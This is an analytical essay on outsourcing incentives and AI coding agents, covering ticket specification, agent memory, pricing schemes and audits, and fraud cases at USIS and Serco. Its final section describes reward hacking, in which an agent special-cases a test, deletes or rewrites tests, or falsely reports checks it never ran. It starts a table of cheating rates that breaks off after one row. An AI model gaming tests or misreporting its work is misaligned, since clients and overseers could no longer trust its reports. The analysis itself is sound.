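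Jiang and colleagues then had the agent practise on the same projects. They hid the code of existing functions, asked the agent to rewrite them, and showed it where its versions behaved differently from the originals. The agent turned these differences into notes, and the system displayed the relevant notes whenever the agent opened the code they concerned. This raised success to 32.1%, though the gain varied greatly by model. Success rose from 16.0% to 42.8% with GPT-5.5 but only from 26.0% to 27.5% with Qwen3.6-Plus. Two engineers examined 75 of the notes and classed about 35% as business rules, 24% as the project's usual ways of calling its components, and 23% as unstated assumptions about what a function receives and returns.

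Practice can uncover these rules because they affect how the existing code behaves. The supplier could have recovered some of FRONTEND's forgotten rules this way, but could not have learned from practice which of them the business still wanted.

Some decisions leave no trace in the code. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents (2026)* describes a small test in which a project contained two equivalent login modules and the team had decided to use only one. Without a record of the decision, agents called the choice a tie and guessed, and they picked the wrong module every time. When an earlier session had recorded the decision, they picked the right one every time. Stronger and weaker models did equally well, since even a skilled model can't work out from the code what the team agreed. The test had only five repetitions, so it is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

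Agents face similar gaps outside programming. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions about a fictional company with realistic sales, support and contract records. When the question or a company document stated every rule, the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly. Eight questions each depended on an unstated fact, and each agent tried them three times. The best agent was right in 18 of 24 attempts, and four of the six models were right in 6 or fewer.

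One of these questions asked how much service credit a customer was owed. The contract record listed zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer opened an urgent support ticket, up to fifteen. The customer had done so in four months, so the correct answer was 15%. The scores show that a strong agent can apply a company's written rules well and still miss a promise made in conversation. They do not measure how much hidden facts lower success in general, because the two sets of questions differ in other ways and Gruenbaum and colleagues deliberately chose questions whose obvious answer was wrong.

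### Incomplete tickets and unasked questions

Even when someone at the client knows the missing fact, the person writing the ticket often leaves it out. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured how such omissions affect an agent's work on real bug reports. They identified six kinds of information that reports often lack: the error itself, the expected behaviour, how to implement the fix, outside references, steps to reproduce the problem, and the software version or environment. They then removed one to three kinds from each report and gave 700 of the shortened reports to an agent. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7%. Information about the error had the strongest association with success, followed by implementation details, but the margins of uncertainty overlap, so this ranking is tentative.

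An agent could recover some of this loss by asking questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave agents shortened bug reports and let them question a simulated user who had the full version. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 reached 59% and 54% of theirs. Without an instruction to ask, the models almost never did. Encouragement helped some of them, and Sonnet 4 correctly judged whether a report was complete 89% of the time when the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success. When asking was optional, Qwen 3 Coder never asked, regardless of the prompt's wording.

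These models are now old, but newer ones still seldom ask for clarification. In the AM-Bench experiment, Huang and colleagues ran five models from 2026 in four harnesses. Agents with incomplete instructions asked for clarification in only 9 to 11% of runs under three of the harnesses and in 27% under the fourth, NullClaw. Since the models were the same in all four, the software around a model strongly affects how often it asks, and a client can change that software more easily than it can retrain a model.

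In AM-Bench, the two GPT models had the highest success rates of the five when instructions were complete and the lowest when they were incomplete. A client that tries out agents on carefully written tickets before buying could therefore choose the wrong agent for the tickets its staff really write.

Someone at the client has to answer each question, so more questions are not always better. In *Ambig-SWE*, Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked roughly four questions per ticket, mostly about things it couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked six when the researchers forced it to, including some that the code would have answered. In *Asking What Matters*, a small model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions led to the same success rate as GPT-5, with 3.0 questions per ticket compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Both experiments used simulated users who replied at once and could consult the full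 report, whereas a real colleague may be away or may not know the answer.

### Staff turnover and agent memory

When a supplier's employee leaves, what the client taught them is lost. In CORPORATEPAY, one key person acquired valuable knowledge about the client and then left. The supplier in SUBSIDPAY used experienced staff to set up its team and later replaced them with less experienced people. After each departure, the client's employees had to explain the same things again. Turnover was not the main problem everywhere, since FRONTEND had high extra costs despite little turnover.

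Some AI agents begin every ticket as a new employee would. *Inside the Scaffold (2026)*, a comparison of the source code of coding agents, lists five that learn nothing from one task to the next. One of them is OpenHands, which Jiang and colleagues and both bug-report experiments used, so their results without added notes or answers are for an agent with no memory of earlier tasks. Five agents designed for everyday interactive use, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, keep information between sessions. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research (2026)* notes that such memory is often little more than a set of indexed text files.

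Unlike an employee's memory, a text file stays with the firm when the employee leaves, and a new agent can read it in seconds. However, an agent can read a rule and still break it. For *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected cases from real coding sessions in which a user had corrected an agent, and built 19 new tasks to test whether agents would follow the same preferences later. The tasks contained 29 checks, such as whether the agent had cleaned up after itself.

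| What the agent had | Checks passed, average of six models (%) |
|---|---|
| No record of earlier corrections | 31.6 |
| A memory system that retrieved past corrections | 42.5 |
| All the rules, written out in full | 55.0 |
| Relevant rules, plus automatic checks of the agent's work | 70.1 |

Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to follow it. Automatic checks helped by catching violations while the agent could still correct them. The test is small, and Zhou and colleagues designed the checking system that performed best, but it is still striking that agents broke nearly half of the rules they could see. A client that corrects an agent once should not assume that the correction will last, even if the agent has stored it.

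*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studied instruction files that developers keep in a project for coding agents to read, and found that agents followed the instructions well. Zhou and colleagues probably got a different result because they built their tasks from rules that agents had already broken at least once, which makes the tasks harder than average.

Gloaguen and colleagues also found that the files did not significantly improve the success rate. On 138 tasks from 12 projects, files written by developers raised it by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and files written by AI lowered it slightly. Both kinds made agents explore and test more, and costs rose by over 20% on average.

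But the design of the experiment made it hard for the files to help. Many of the original task descriptions were vague, so the researchers first had a model rewrite them to be complete. They also measured success only by whether tests passed, which gives an agent no credit for following a company convention that the tests do not cover. The results are a good reason to leave out general descriptions of the code, which agents can work out themselves, but a weak reason to leave out unwritten rules. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that the project does not already document, such as unusual conventions.

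The choice between teaching and specifying is therefore less distinct with agents. FRONTEND's programmers could learn from a client sitting next to them, including things nobody had thought to write down. An agent can learn something similar by practising on old code, but otherwise the client has to teach it by writing the knowledge down and making sure the agent uses it.

### One ticket, rewritten

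Suppose the firm with the invoicing program writes this ticket: "Invoices crash for some customers. Please fix." An agent might discover that apostrophes cause the crash, delete them from every customer's name and close the ticket. The invoices would print. But if the firm's accountant uses separate software that matches payments to customers by the exact spelling of their names, payments from every O'Brien would stop matching. The agent could not have foreseen this from the invoicing code.

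A better ticket would keep the original request and add these lines:

| Added line | Knowledge it supplies |
|---|---|
| "Printing an invoice for O'Brien Ltd stops with a database error. The full message is attached." | What the error is |
| "To see it, open the test copy, add a customer called O'Brien and press Print." | How to reproduce it |
| "It began when we installed version 12 of the database." | The version in which it occurs |
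| "The invoice should print the name exactly as the customer wrote it." | The expected behaviour |
| "Statements, reminders, credit notes and refunds use the same lookup code. Fix it there and check all four screens." | How the firm's programs depend on each other |
| "Do not change stored names. Our accountant's software matches them by spelling." | A business rule from outside the code |
| "Work only on the test copy." | A limit on what the agent may do |
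| "Add a test with an apostrophe in the name, and list the screens you checked." | What the client wants to receive besides the fix |
| "If the fix needs a change to the database itself, stop and ask Maria in accounts." | When to ask, and whom |

An agent could probably find the shared lookup code by itself, so that line mostly saves it time and shows it that the other screens matter. It could never find the information about the accountant. If the writer has time for only a few additions, the best are the limits and the facts from outside the code, because the finished work may not show that they were missing. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend that users state permitted actions and data access first.

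The rules about stored names and the test copy apply to every ticket, so the client should put them in a permanent instruction file and, where possible, have the system enforce them. The other lines apply only to this ticket. Adding detail stops making sense once the client is naming the exact lines of code to change, because by then it has already done most of the programmer's job.

The writer may still leave something out because it seems too obvious to mention. FRONTEND's project manager found that the supplier's staff rarely admitted to not understanding an explanation, so the client had them present what they had learned, which exposed misunderstandings. A client can likewise ask an agent for its plan and assumptions before it changes anything. In this case, a plan to delete the apostrophes would take a few seconds to read and reject.

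## Setting targets and payment

A supplier may profit from doing less than a ticket requires, even when the ticket fully specifies the work. What the client pays for determines how much the supplier can gain and which part of the work suffers.

### Four ways to pay for one ticket

In the earlier example of the apostrophe bug, the programmer costs the supplier $40 an hour and needs five hours for careful work, or three if he skips the test and the other screens.

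Suppose the client pays $60 an hour. The supplier then makes a profit of $100 on the careful job and $60 on the quick one, so it has no reason to skip the two hours and some reason to add hours that nobody needs. It can also increase its profit by using cheaper staff. If it bills the same $60 for a trainee who costs $25 an hour, it makes $175 on five hours of work. Gopal and Koka, in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, identify both weaker staff and needless extra work as risks of hourly software contracts.

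Hourly pay also suits AI agents poorly, because a supplier that replaces five hours of labour with a few minutes of computing loses most of its revenue. Mottau and McNamara report in *AI agents* that interest is growing in gain-share contracts, in which the two sides split the savings, and they warn clients against loopholes that let one side game the formula. One likely loophole is the estimate of what the work would have cost without AI, because the supplier gains by inflating it.

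A fixed price of $300 reverses the incentive. The supplier keeps $100 from the careful job and $180 from the quick one, so it saves on whatever the client won't notice. It pays for its own mistakes only if they appear before the client accepts the work or during a warranty.

Paying per closed ticket strengthens the temptation to rush when more tickets are always waiting. In 30 hours the programmer can close six tickets carefully, for a profit of $600, or ten quickly, for $1,800. The supplier also gains by picking the easy tickets and splitting one fault into two tickets.

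The client could add a penalty tied to a quality target, say $100 whenever a bug comes back within 30 days. In the earlier example, skipping the hidden work led to a costly repair one time in ten. If half of those faults appear within 30 days, the supplier expects to pay $5 a ticket in penalties and still saves $80 by skipping the work. The penalty would have to reach $1,600 to offset that saving. Few suppliers would accept a penalty more than five times the price of the ticket, because careful work sometimes fails too.

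A target also encourages metric gaming, which means improving a measured number without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making it worse. Here the supplier could ask the client to open a new ticket whenever a bug returns, so that the old ticket never counts as reopened.

### More targets and less satisfied clients

A client that distrusts a single target may add several more. *IT Outsourcing Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Fitoussi and Gurbaxani, 2012) found that contracts with hard-to-measure goals used weaker direct incentives and more performance metrics, and that outcomes were less often satisfactory when contracts had more metrics.

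Their data came from a 2005 survey of senior IT executives at 42 mostly very large firms, covering 55 contracts. The executives rated the importance of each goal from 1 to 5, listed the metrics in the contract, and rated how well the contract had met their expectations for each goal. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani treated the use of a metric as a sign of a direct incentive, so they could not tell a large bonus from a small one.

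Their results on contract design fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. A client that cares about quality should hesitate to reward cost cuts, because the supplier can achieve them by lowering quality. About 65% of the contracts included a metric for reductions in IT costs. For each extra point by which an executive rated quality above cost, the odds that the contract included such a metric were about a third lower, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Contracts also had about 1.7 more metrics for each point by which the executive rated quality above the average goal.

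The result on satisfaction surprised Fitoussi and Gurbaxani. Each additional metric was associated with a quality achievement score 0.096 points lower, or about half a point for five extra metrics. The researchers suggest that extra metrics prevent a supplier from inflating any single one. A help desk judged only on speed can rush its callers, but it will slow down once the client also measures care. The overall service may then improve even as the speed score falls, and a client that expected top marks on both will be disappointed. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether the overall service improved.

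A simpler explanation is that difficult projects are given more metrics and also turn out worse. Suppose half of all contracts are easy, with three metrics and an average score of 3.5, and the other half are hard, with eight metrics and an average score of 3.0. Each extra metric would then be associated with a score 0.1 points lower, almost exactly what the survey found, even if metrics had no effect on scores.

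The study cannot rule this out. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani accounted for the deal's value, the assets transferred to the supplier and the share of the IT budget involved, but only when explaining how many metrics a contract had. Their estimate for satisfaction adjusts for the importance of the client's goals but not for the project's difficulty. *Contract specificity and its performance implications* gives the rival explanation some support by arguing that complexity, ambiguous measurement and the difficulty of changing supplier determine how detailed IT contracts are. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani say they cannot separate cause from correlation.

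A client therefore has no good reason to delete metrics in the hope of better service, but it also can't expect a long list to protect a goal that none of the metrics covers. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani report that Xerox's contract with the supplier EDS had detailed metrics for many goals but none for some of the less tangible ones. Some years later, Xerox felt that EDS had invested too little in those.

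Setting each target separately can also cause trouble, because one service often affects another. A supplier that restarts a server immediately to meet an uptime target may erase evidence that its repair team needs. In the theoretical model of *Interdependencies in IT Infrastructure Services*, treating services as independent is best only in limited settings where neither side minds risk.

### Fixed price and hourly pay in offshore software

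Gopal and Koka studied 105 completed projects at a large software company in Bangalore, 61 at a fixed price and 44 paid by time and materials. After they adjusted for project size and length, stability of requirements, staff turnover and other differences, quality was higher under fixed prices, although the arithmetic of the apostrophe ticket suggests it should be lower. The company made more profit on time and materials.

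*The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010), also by Gopal and Koka, offers an explanation based on 100 projects by a leading Indian vendor. A vendor on a fixed-price contract pays for any overrun, so it assigns better-trained staff. Higher quality was associated with higher profit margins only under these contracts. Under time-and-materials contracts, the client pays for the hours spent on rework, so the vendor has less to gain from avoiding it.

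The two kinds of contract also tend to cover different kinds of work. *Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2003) studied 93 offshore projects and found that uncertain requirements, team size and staff shortages helped explain which contract the two sides chose. According to Fitoussi and Gurbaxani's summary of that study, riskier projects were more likely to use time and materials. Hourly projects could then look worse because they were harder. Gopal and Koka's results stayed broadly the same after they adjusted for unstable requirements and statistically corrected for the choice of contract.

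Such a correction is only as good as its account of why the two sides chose the contract, and the vendor may know things that the researchers don't. Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan (2008), in *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects*, concluded that the vendor would prefer a fixed price for larger and longer projects, where it can profit from knowing its own abilities better than the client does, and time and materials when staff were likely to leave.

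The measure of quality matters even more for quality shading. The vendor's own business managers rated each project, because Gopal and Koka judged that clients would struggle to evaluate the software. In the 46 projects with defect records, higher ratings went with fewer defects in acceptance testing and fewer requests for modification. But both counts include only problems that somebody found, so a missing regression test or a careless change to another screen might appear in neither. The studies are decent evidence that a fixed price encourages a supplier to avoid faults it would have to repair at its own expense, but weak evidence about faults that surface after the warranty ends.

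Gopal and Koka also looked at how flexibly the two sides handled payment, warranties, testing, disputes and project management. Flexibility was associated with higher quality under time-and-materials contracts but made almost no difference under fixed-price contracts. They suggest that a cooperative vendor might send more qualified people than an hourly contract requires. A client paying by the hour therefore has more reason to maintain a good relationship with the vendor than one paying a fixed price.

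### Rewards for beating a co-worker

Instead of setting a target, a client can reward whoever does best. Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, tested this at a Chicago call centre, where they hired 81 people for one shift each to raise money for a charity. The workers made more than 6,500 calls from lists that mixed past donors with "cold" numbers from telephone directories. About 7% of calls to past donors produced a pledge, compared with 0.6% of cold calls. Workers had instructions to call every number in order, because the charity also wanted new donors.

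The researchers randomly assigned applicants to different pay schemes. One group earned a flat $12 an hour. In another group, each worker earned $8 an hour and competed with a co-worker for a bonus of $8 an hour, which went to the one who raised more in pledges. Workers marked the result of each call on paper and did not know that the researchers would compare their marks with the phone records.

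Under flat pay, 8 of 16 workers skipped at least one cold number and recorded a false result, compared with 15 of 16 under competitive pay. Some of these false entries amounted to sabotage because they left the poor prospect on the list for the competitor to call. The share of workers who sabotaged a competitor this way rose from 31% to 63%, though with so few workers that difference could be due to chance.

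The gain in output was much less clear than the increase in cheating. Only the increase in reported pledges came close to statistical significance, and a reported pledge often brought in no money. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that competitive pay raised productivity. Output rose clearly in a third group, which competed for the same bonus but also got an unexpected raise in base pay to $16 an hour. In that group, 53% of workers brought in at least one actual donation, compared with 12.5% under flat pay, and 69% skipped cold numbers and lied about it.

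Bonuses don't explain all of the corner-cutting, since half of the workers on flat pay also cut corners, with nothing to gain in wages. Flory and colleagues note, however, that some of the false entries could have been simple mistakes. The workers also did only a single shift and had no future with the employer to protect, so a long-term supplier might behave better.

If a client runs two suppliers from a shared queue and sends more work to whichever closes more tickets, it creates a similar contest. Each supplier gains by taking the easy tickets and leaving the hard ones for the other. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani cite Cragg's study of American job-training programmes, where providers rewarded for placing trainees in jobs enrolled people who were more able and easier to place. Assigning tickets at random would prevent this, though each supplier could still rush the tickets it received.

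### How AI vendors charge

AI vendors sell similar work by different units. The three common ones are the token, the seat and the resolved query.

Charging per token resembles charging by the hour. If a vendor charges $5 per million tokens and an agent uses 400,000 on the apostrophe bug, the client pays $2. If the agent also checks the other screens and uses a million in total, the client pays $5. The vendor has no reason to discourage those checks, but it also earns money when the agent reads irrelevant files or tries the same failed repair six times. The client pays for all these tokens, whether or not the agent fixes the bug.

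A seat is a licence for one employee to use the software. If a vendor charges only per seat, it earns the same however many queries its AI handles, so it saves money by using less computing on each one or by limiting use. Vendors can combine seat prices with other charges. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, includes an allowance of automated resolutions in most plans, which depends on the type of plan and the number of seats. Under its earlier terms, the allowance was 5 to 15 resolutions per seat per month, so a client with 20 seats on the Team plan got 100 a month. Clients could buy more, or pause the AI when the allowance ran out.

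Its competitor Intercom charges for results. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's agent Fin costs $0.99 for each conversation it resolves. A resolution counts as confirmed if the customer replies with something like "that helped", and as assumed if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. For clients that use Fin with another company's help desk, an assumed resolution requires 24 hours of silence from the customer. Those clients also pay a base price of $49 a month, which covers the first 50 resolutions.

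Under this arrangement, the client doesn't pay for attempts that end with a request for more help, and the vendor bears the cost of the computing they use. But the vendor also gets paid when a wrong answer ends the conversation. When a customer stops replying, Intercom charges $0.99 if Fin has guessed at an answer, but nothing if it has asked a clarifying question. The terms therefore favour guessing over asking, although this is not evidence that Intercom designed or trained Fin to guess.

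### Ten conversations and three success rates

Suppose the shop that sold the broken kettle uses Fin within Intercom's own software and has these ten conversations:

| | What happens | Does Intercom charge? | Did Fin solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fin finds a late parcel, and the customer thanks it | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Fin explains how to return a toaster, and the customer says that helped | Yes | Yes |
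| 3 | Fin gives the correct opening hours, and the customer leaves | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Fin explains how to descale a kettle, and the customer leaves | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Fin gives the wrong warranty period, and the customer believes it and leaves | Yes | No |
| 6 | Fin misses the point, and the customer leaves annoyed and shops elsewhere | Yes | No |
| 7 | Fin misses the point, and the customer leaves and phones the shop | Yes | No |
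| 8 | Fin's answer doesn't work, and the customer returns to the same conversation the next day and gets help from an employee | No, Intercom cancels the charge | No |
| 9 | The customer asks for a person, and Fin passes the conversation on | No | No |
| 10 | Fin asks which model the customer owns and gets no reply | No | No |

Intercom would charge $6.93 for seven conversations, and the apparent success rate would be 70%. Fin solved four problems, so the true rate is 40% and the shop would pay about $1.73 for each problem solved. If only confirmed resolutions counted, the bill would fall to $1.98 and the success rate to 20%. That would be unfair to Intercom, because the customers in conversations 3 and 4 got good answers but didn't say so.

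Five of the ten customers left in silence, and the whole gap between 20% and 70% comes from how the vendor counts them. Even a customer's confirmation doesn't guarantee that the answer was right, because the customer in conversation 5 believed the wrong answer and could just as easily have said thank you. The shop could estimate the true rate by asking some of the silent customers whether they got what they needed.

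Intercom's terms are also unclear about charges when a customer asks for a person. Sher writes that Intercom never charges when a customer explicitly does this. But according to an answer further down the same page, if Fin is set to collect information first and the customer goes silent without providing it, the conversation counts as resolved and Intercom charges for it. A client that uses this setting should ask which rule applies.

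Zendesk now uses one count for its bill and another for its headline figure. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* distinguishes verified resolutions, which its evaluation confirmed as complete and satisfactory, from contained ones, which the AI handled without that confirmation. Until 18 May 2026, the reported resolution rate was

verified ÷ (unassisted conversations + assisted escalations + contained + verified) × 100.

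Since then, the numerator has included both contained and verified conversations, though Zendesk still bills only for verified resolutions. If its evaluation had classed conversations 1 to 4 as verified and 5 to 7 as contained, and counted the other three only in the total, the reported rate would have risen from 40% to 70% on the day of the change, with the same answers and the same bill. If a manager had set the AI a target of 60%, it would have gone from missing the target to meeting it.

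Billing only for verified resolutions is stricter than billing whenever the customer stops replying, but it relies on the seller's judgment. Zendesk's earlier terms required an AI evaluation to find the bot's reply relevant after 72 hours without activity. The reply in conversation 5 that gave the wrong warranty period would arguably have passed, since it was relevant to the question.

### Cheaper models and less computing

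An AI vendor can also save money on the computing behind each answer, which the client never sees. It can send some requests to a cheaper model, run a compressed version of the same model, or have the model reason for less time and retry less often.

Suppose a vendor charges $0.99 per resolution and handles 100 conversations with a model that costs $0.30 per conversation. If 70 count as resolved, the vendor earns $69.30, spends $30 and keeps $39.30. A cheaper model costs $0.05 per conversation and gets 65 counted as resolved. The vendor now earns $64.35, spends $5 and keeps $59.35. It gains about $20 by providing a worse service, and if conversations count as resolved when the customer stops replying, the client may barely notice the drop in the reported rate.

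Whether a vendor breaks an agreement by using a cheaper model depends on what the client bought. A vendor paid per resolution has sold a result and may be free to choose the model. A vendor that charges a premium price per token for a named model, but secretly runs a cheaper one, isn't delivering what it sold. Paying per token doesn't protect the client from this, because the vendor keeps the difference in cost on every token.

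As described earlier, the vendor's choices about computing lowered the quality of Claude Code, but the vendor did not secretly switch models. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's example of a medical-records service does involve a secret switch, but it is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how many vendors do this.

A client can check which model a vendor is using by testing how it behaves. This is more reliable than asking the model for its name, because the vendor can instruct a model to give any name. If the promised model's weights, the numbers that define it, are public, the client can run its own copy, send the same prompts to it and to the vendor's model, and test whether the answers differ by more than chance. If the weights are secret, the client can keep a set of old tickets with known solutions, run them when the contract starts and repeat them every month.

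Such a test can easily catch a complete substitution. Suppose the promised model solves 80% of the client's test tickets and a cheaper one solves 60%. On 200 tickets, the client would expect about 160 successes from the first and 120 from the second, while chance typically moves the count by only about six. But if the vendor diverts one request in ten to the cheaper model, the expected count falls only to 156, a drop that chance could easily produce. The client would need about 3,000 test tickets to detect that reliably, even if it knew the 80% figure exactly.

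A vendor could also recognise the test tickets and send them to the better model, so the client should mix them with its ordinary work and vary their wording. Even then, a drop in the score would not show whether the vendor had swapped the model, shortened its reasoning or released an update that happened to be worse at this client's work. Comparison with a public copy is more sensitive, but it can also pick up harmless differences in hardware or settings. Either audit can give the client grounds to demand an explanation and use any remedies in its contract, but it cannot show what the vendor intended.

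## Recognising work that is reported done but is not

Targets and payments rely on a record of the supplier's work, and the supplier usually writes much of that record. A closed ticket shows only that somebody marked the work as finished.

### Three ways to look productive

Suppose a supplier runs a client's support desk and has to close 90% of tickets within 48 hours. It is falling behind and wants to raise its percentage.

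The vendor could choose easy cases, such as password resets, and leave database faults in the queue. It would have done the work on every ticket it closed, but the client's hardest problems would wait longest.

It could technically meet the target without fixing the problem. In the 48th hour, it could close the ticket and ask the customer to open a new one if the problem continues. Or it could mark the ticket as waiting for the customer, which stops the clock. The times in the record would be accurate, but the customer would still have the problem.

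False completion means reporting work as done or checked when it is not, such as marking a ticket "fixed and tested" when nobody fixed or tested it. Some of the call-centre workers studied by Flory and colleagues did this when they recorded false results for numbers they had skipped.

Choosing easy cases or meeting only the letter of a target may break no rule, so the client's remedy is to assign the tickets itself or rewrite the target. Reporting unfinished work as done is a false statement, and the client may be able to refuse payment or sue over it. The three practices also leave different patterns in ticket data, though each pattern can have an innocent cause.

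| Act | Traces in the ticket data | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy cases | Closures rise while the hardest open tickets get older | The hard tickets are waiting for an answer from the client |
| Meeting the letter of a target | Closures bunch just inside the deadline; customers reopen tickets or file new ones about the same fault; many clocks stand paused | Staff work on the most urgent tickets first; the customer has a second, separate fault |
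| False completion | Nobody opened the file or ran the test; one account closes more tickets than a person could handle | One repair resolved many duplicate tickets; the work took place outside the ticket system |

A client can often learn more by combining two traces, such as when tickets are closed and how often customers reopen them. Suppose a supplier has 48 hours to close each ticket, and it closes 20 in the 47th hour and 60 in the 48th. Some of the increase may be honest effort, since deadlines make people hurry. But if customers usually reopen 5% of closed tickets and reopen 25% of those closed in the final hour, 15 of the 60 come back instead of the expected 3. The supplier probably closed many of them too soon.

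### USIS and the missing reviews

U.S. Investigations Services (USIS) did background checks for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), a federal agency, on people who held or wanted US government jobs. The contracts required a USIS reviewer to check every report in a case before the company submitted the case. OPM paid between $95 and $2,500 per case, about 90% of it on submission, according to the House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014).

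The US Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint* (2014) accuses USIS of skipping many of these reviews between March 2008 and September 2012. The two sides later settled without any finding of liability, so this remains an allegation.

According to the complaint, reviewers entered "Review Complete" in OPM's computer system after checking a report. Once every report in a case had that entry, the system released the case and OPM owed USIS the first payment. The government alleges that USIS managers set revenue goals, worked out how many cases the company had to submit to reach them, and had staff release reports that no reviewer had checked. Staff called this "dumping" or "flushing". They did it by hand at first and later used a program that could mark large numbers of reports "Review Complete" at once.

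The government alleged that at least 665,000 USIS investigations, about 40% of the company's total in the period, included at least one report that had not received its review. This figure does not measure how many of the underlying investigations were bad.

Staff allegedly also chose which reviews to skip. They graded reports from 1 to 6 by risk and dumped the sixes first. These were the simplest reports, such as a single record check. Under a second contract, USIS closed some finished cases on OPM's behalf. Staff allegedly used what they learned there to predict which types of case OPM's own employees would examine, and avoided dumping those. If so, the cases OPM examined would have made the rest look better than they were.

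Several traces from the table appear in the government's account. Dumping rose at the end of each month, quarter and year. It stopped while OPM's auditors were on site in September 2011, when cases worth almost $8 million were waiting for review and release. OPM also returned unusually many deficient cases that had been released under one employee's number. Managers allegedly told staff not to log those cases as deficient, so a client that relied on the supplier's log of returned work would have missed the pattern.

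In April 2011 OPM analysed one week of data and found that four USIS employees had released 13,113 reports. That is about 3,278 each, or one every 44 seconds in a 40-hour week. The system's metadata showed that reviewers had never opened many of the reports. When OPM asked for an explanation, USIS blamed software problems. By the government's account, the dumping went on for another 17 months.

The case became public through Blake Percival, USIS's director of fieldwork services. He sued in July 2011 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share in any money recovered. He said USIS had fired him the month before because he refused to dump cases. A court unsealed the suit in October 2013, and the Justice Department filed its own complaint in January 2014.

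USIS blamed a small group of individuals. Government Executive's *Top Contractor for Background Checks Charged With Fraud* (2014) also quotes a defence of the wider process, which was that all 665,000 cases later went through quality reviews at OPM and the agencies that had requested the investigations. Those reviews may well have caught errors, but they were not always independent, because USIS itself did OPM's final review for some types of case under its second contract.

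On top of payment per case, OPM gave USIS about $11.7 million in performance bonuses for 2008 to 2010, and at least 75% of its senior executives' bonuses depended on earnings and revenue targets, according to the House Oversight Committee Democratic staff. By February 2014, 24 USIS officials had left, including the chief executive.

USIS and its parent company filed for bankruptcy in February 2015 and settled that August. The US Department of Justice announced that they had given up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them. Washington Technology's *$30M settlement brings close to USIS saga* (2015) reported that the companies paid the government nothing and did not admit guilt.

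### Serco and the response times

The Serco case is much smaller, but it is better established because Serco confirmed it. From 2006 the company provided urgent care in Cornwall, England, when family doctors' surgeries were closed. Its client was the local primary care trust, part of the National Health Service (NHS), and the contract that began in 2011 was worth about £32 million over five years.

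National requirements set time limits, such as seeing an urgent patient within two hours. Serco got a green rating for a month if it met the limit for at least 95% of patients, amber for 90% to 94.9%, and red below that. According to the National Audit Office's *Memorandum on the provision of the out-of-hours GP service in Cornwall* (2013), two employees made 252 changes to the data between January and June 2012 that were improper or lacked evidence. In 52 cases they altered the times in the original records, sometimes by only a few seconds. They made the other 200 changes in the spreadsheets Serco used to report its performance, most often blaming a delay on the patient.

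The changes affected 0.2% of the 107,000 recorded interactions and made the rating too high on 7 of 152 measures. A few changes were enough because several figures were already close to a threshold. In three of the seven, the reported figure was between 95.01% and 95.10% and the true figure was below 95%. One of these was a January target covering 1,586 calls, where about three calls separated amber from green. This bunching just above a threshold resembles tickets closing just inside a deadline. The largest gap was in February, when Serco reported seeing every emergency patient in time but the true figure was 75%. There were only about a dozen such patients that month.

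Whistleblowers revealed the problem, but the first audit that followed missed it. In March 2012, because of concerns that someone was altering the data, the trust asked its internal auditors to compare Serco's reports with the original records for 80 cases. The auditors found the reports accurate. So few entries had been altered that a random sample of 80 would contain none of them about 83% of the time. The comparison also could not detect cases where an employee had altered the original record, because the report and the record would then agree.

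Serco then assigned two specialists to examine the data for six weeks. They obtained the software company's logs of every change, listened to recorded calls, and compared arrival times with the handwritten logs of the drivers who took doctors to patients' homes. The drivers' logs were useful because the two employees had no control over them. Serco did not extend the audit to 2011, though it told the National Audit Office that similar changes had probably occurred then.

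The changes did not affect what the trust paid. The two employees gave no reason for them, gained no money from them, and left the company by agreement. In July 2013 a parliamentary committee concluded that the whistleblowers' claims were "substantially true", according to Pulse's *Out-of-hours provider 'bullied' whistleblowers*. Healthcare Leader reported that Serco offered to return more than £85,000 in bonuses for 2012, and that its NHS client described the offer to a local newspaper as a gesture of goodwill. Later in 2013 Serco and the client agreed to end the contract 17 months early, in May 2015. According to BBC News' *Serco Cornwall out-of-hours GP contract to end early*, the client said the reason was a redesign of urgent care, so the altered data may not have been the cause.

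### How AI agents get credit for unfinished work

In AI research, the closest counterpart to these cases is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the designer of the score did not intend. An agent could do this in three ways on the apostrophe ticket. Suppose the client's test prints an invoice for a customer called O'Brien. The agent could add a line that handles only the name O'Brien, so that the test passes while invoices for D'Souza still crash. Programmers call this special-casing the test. The agent could also delete the test or rewrite it so that it always passes. Or it could report that it had checked the four other screens without opening them.

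Developers measure this behaviour partly with impossible tasks. A coding problem may have no legitimate solution, so the right response is to say so, and an agent that produces a passing result must have cheated. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives these rates for that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6:

| Type of impossible task | Model | Cheated, ordinary prompt (%) | Cheated, prompt against cheating (%) |
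|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
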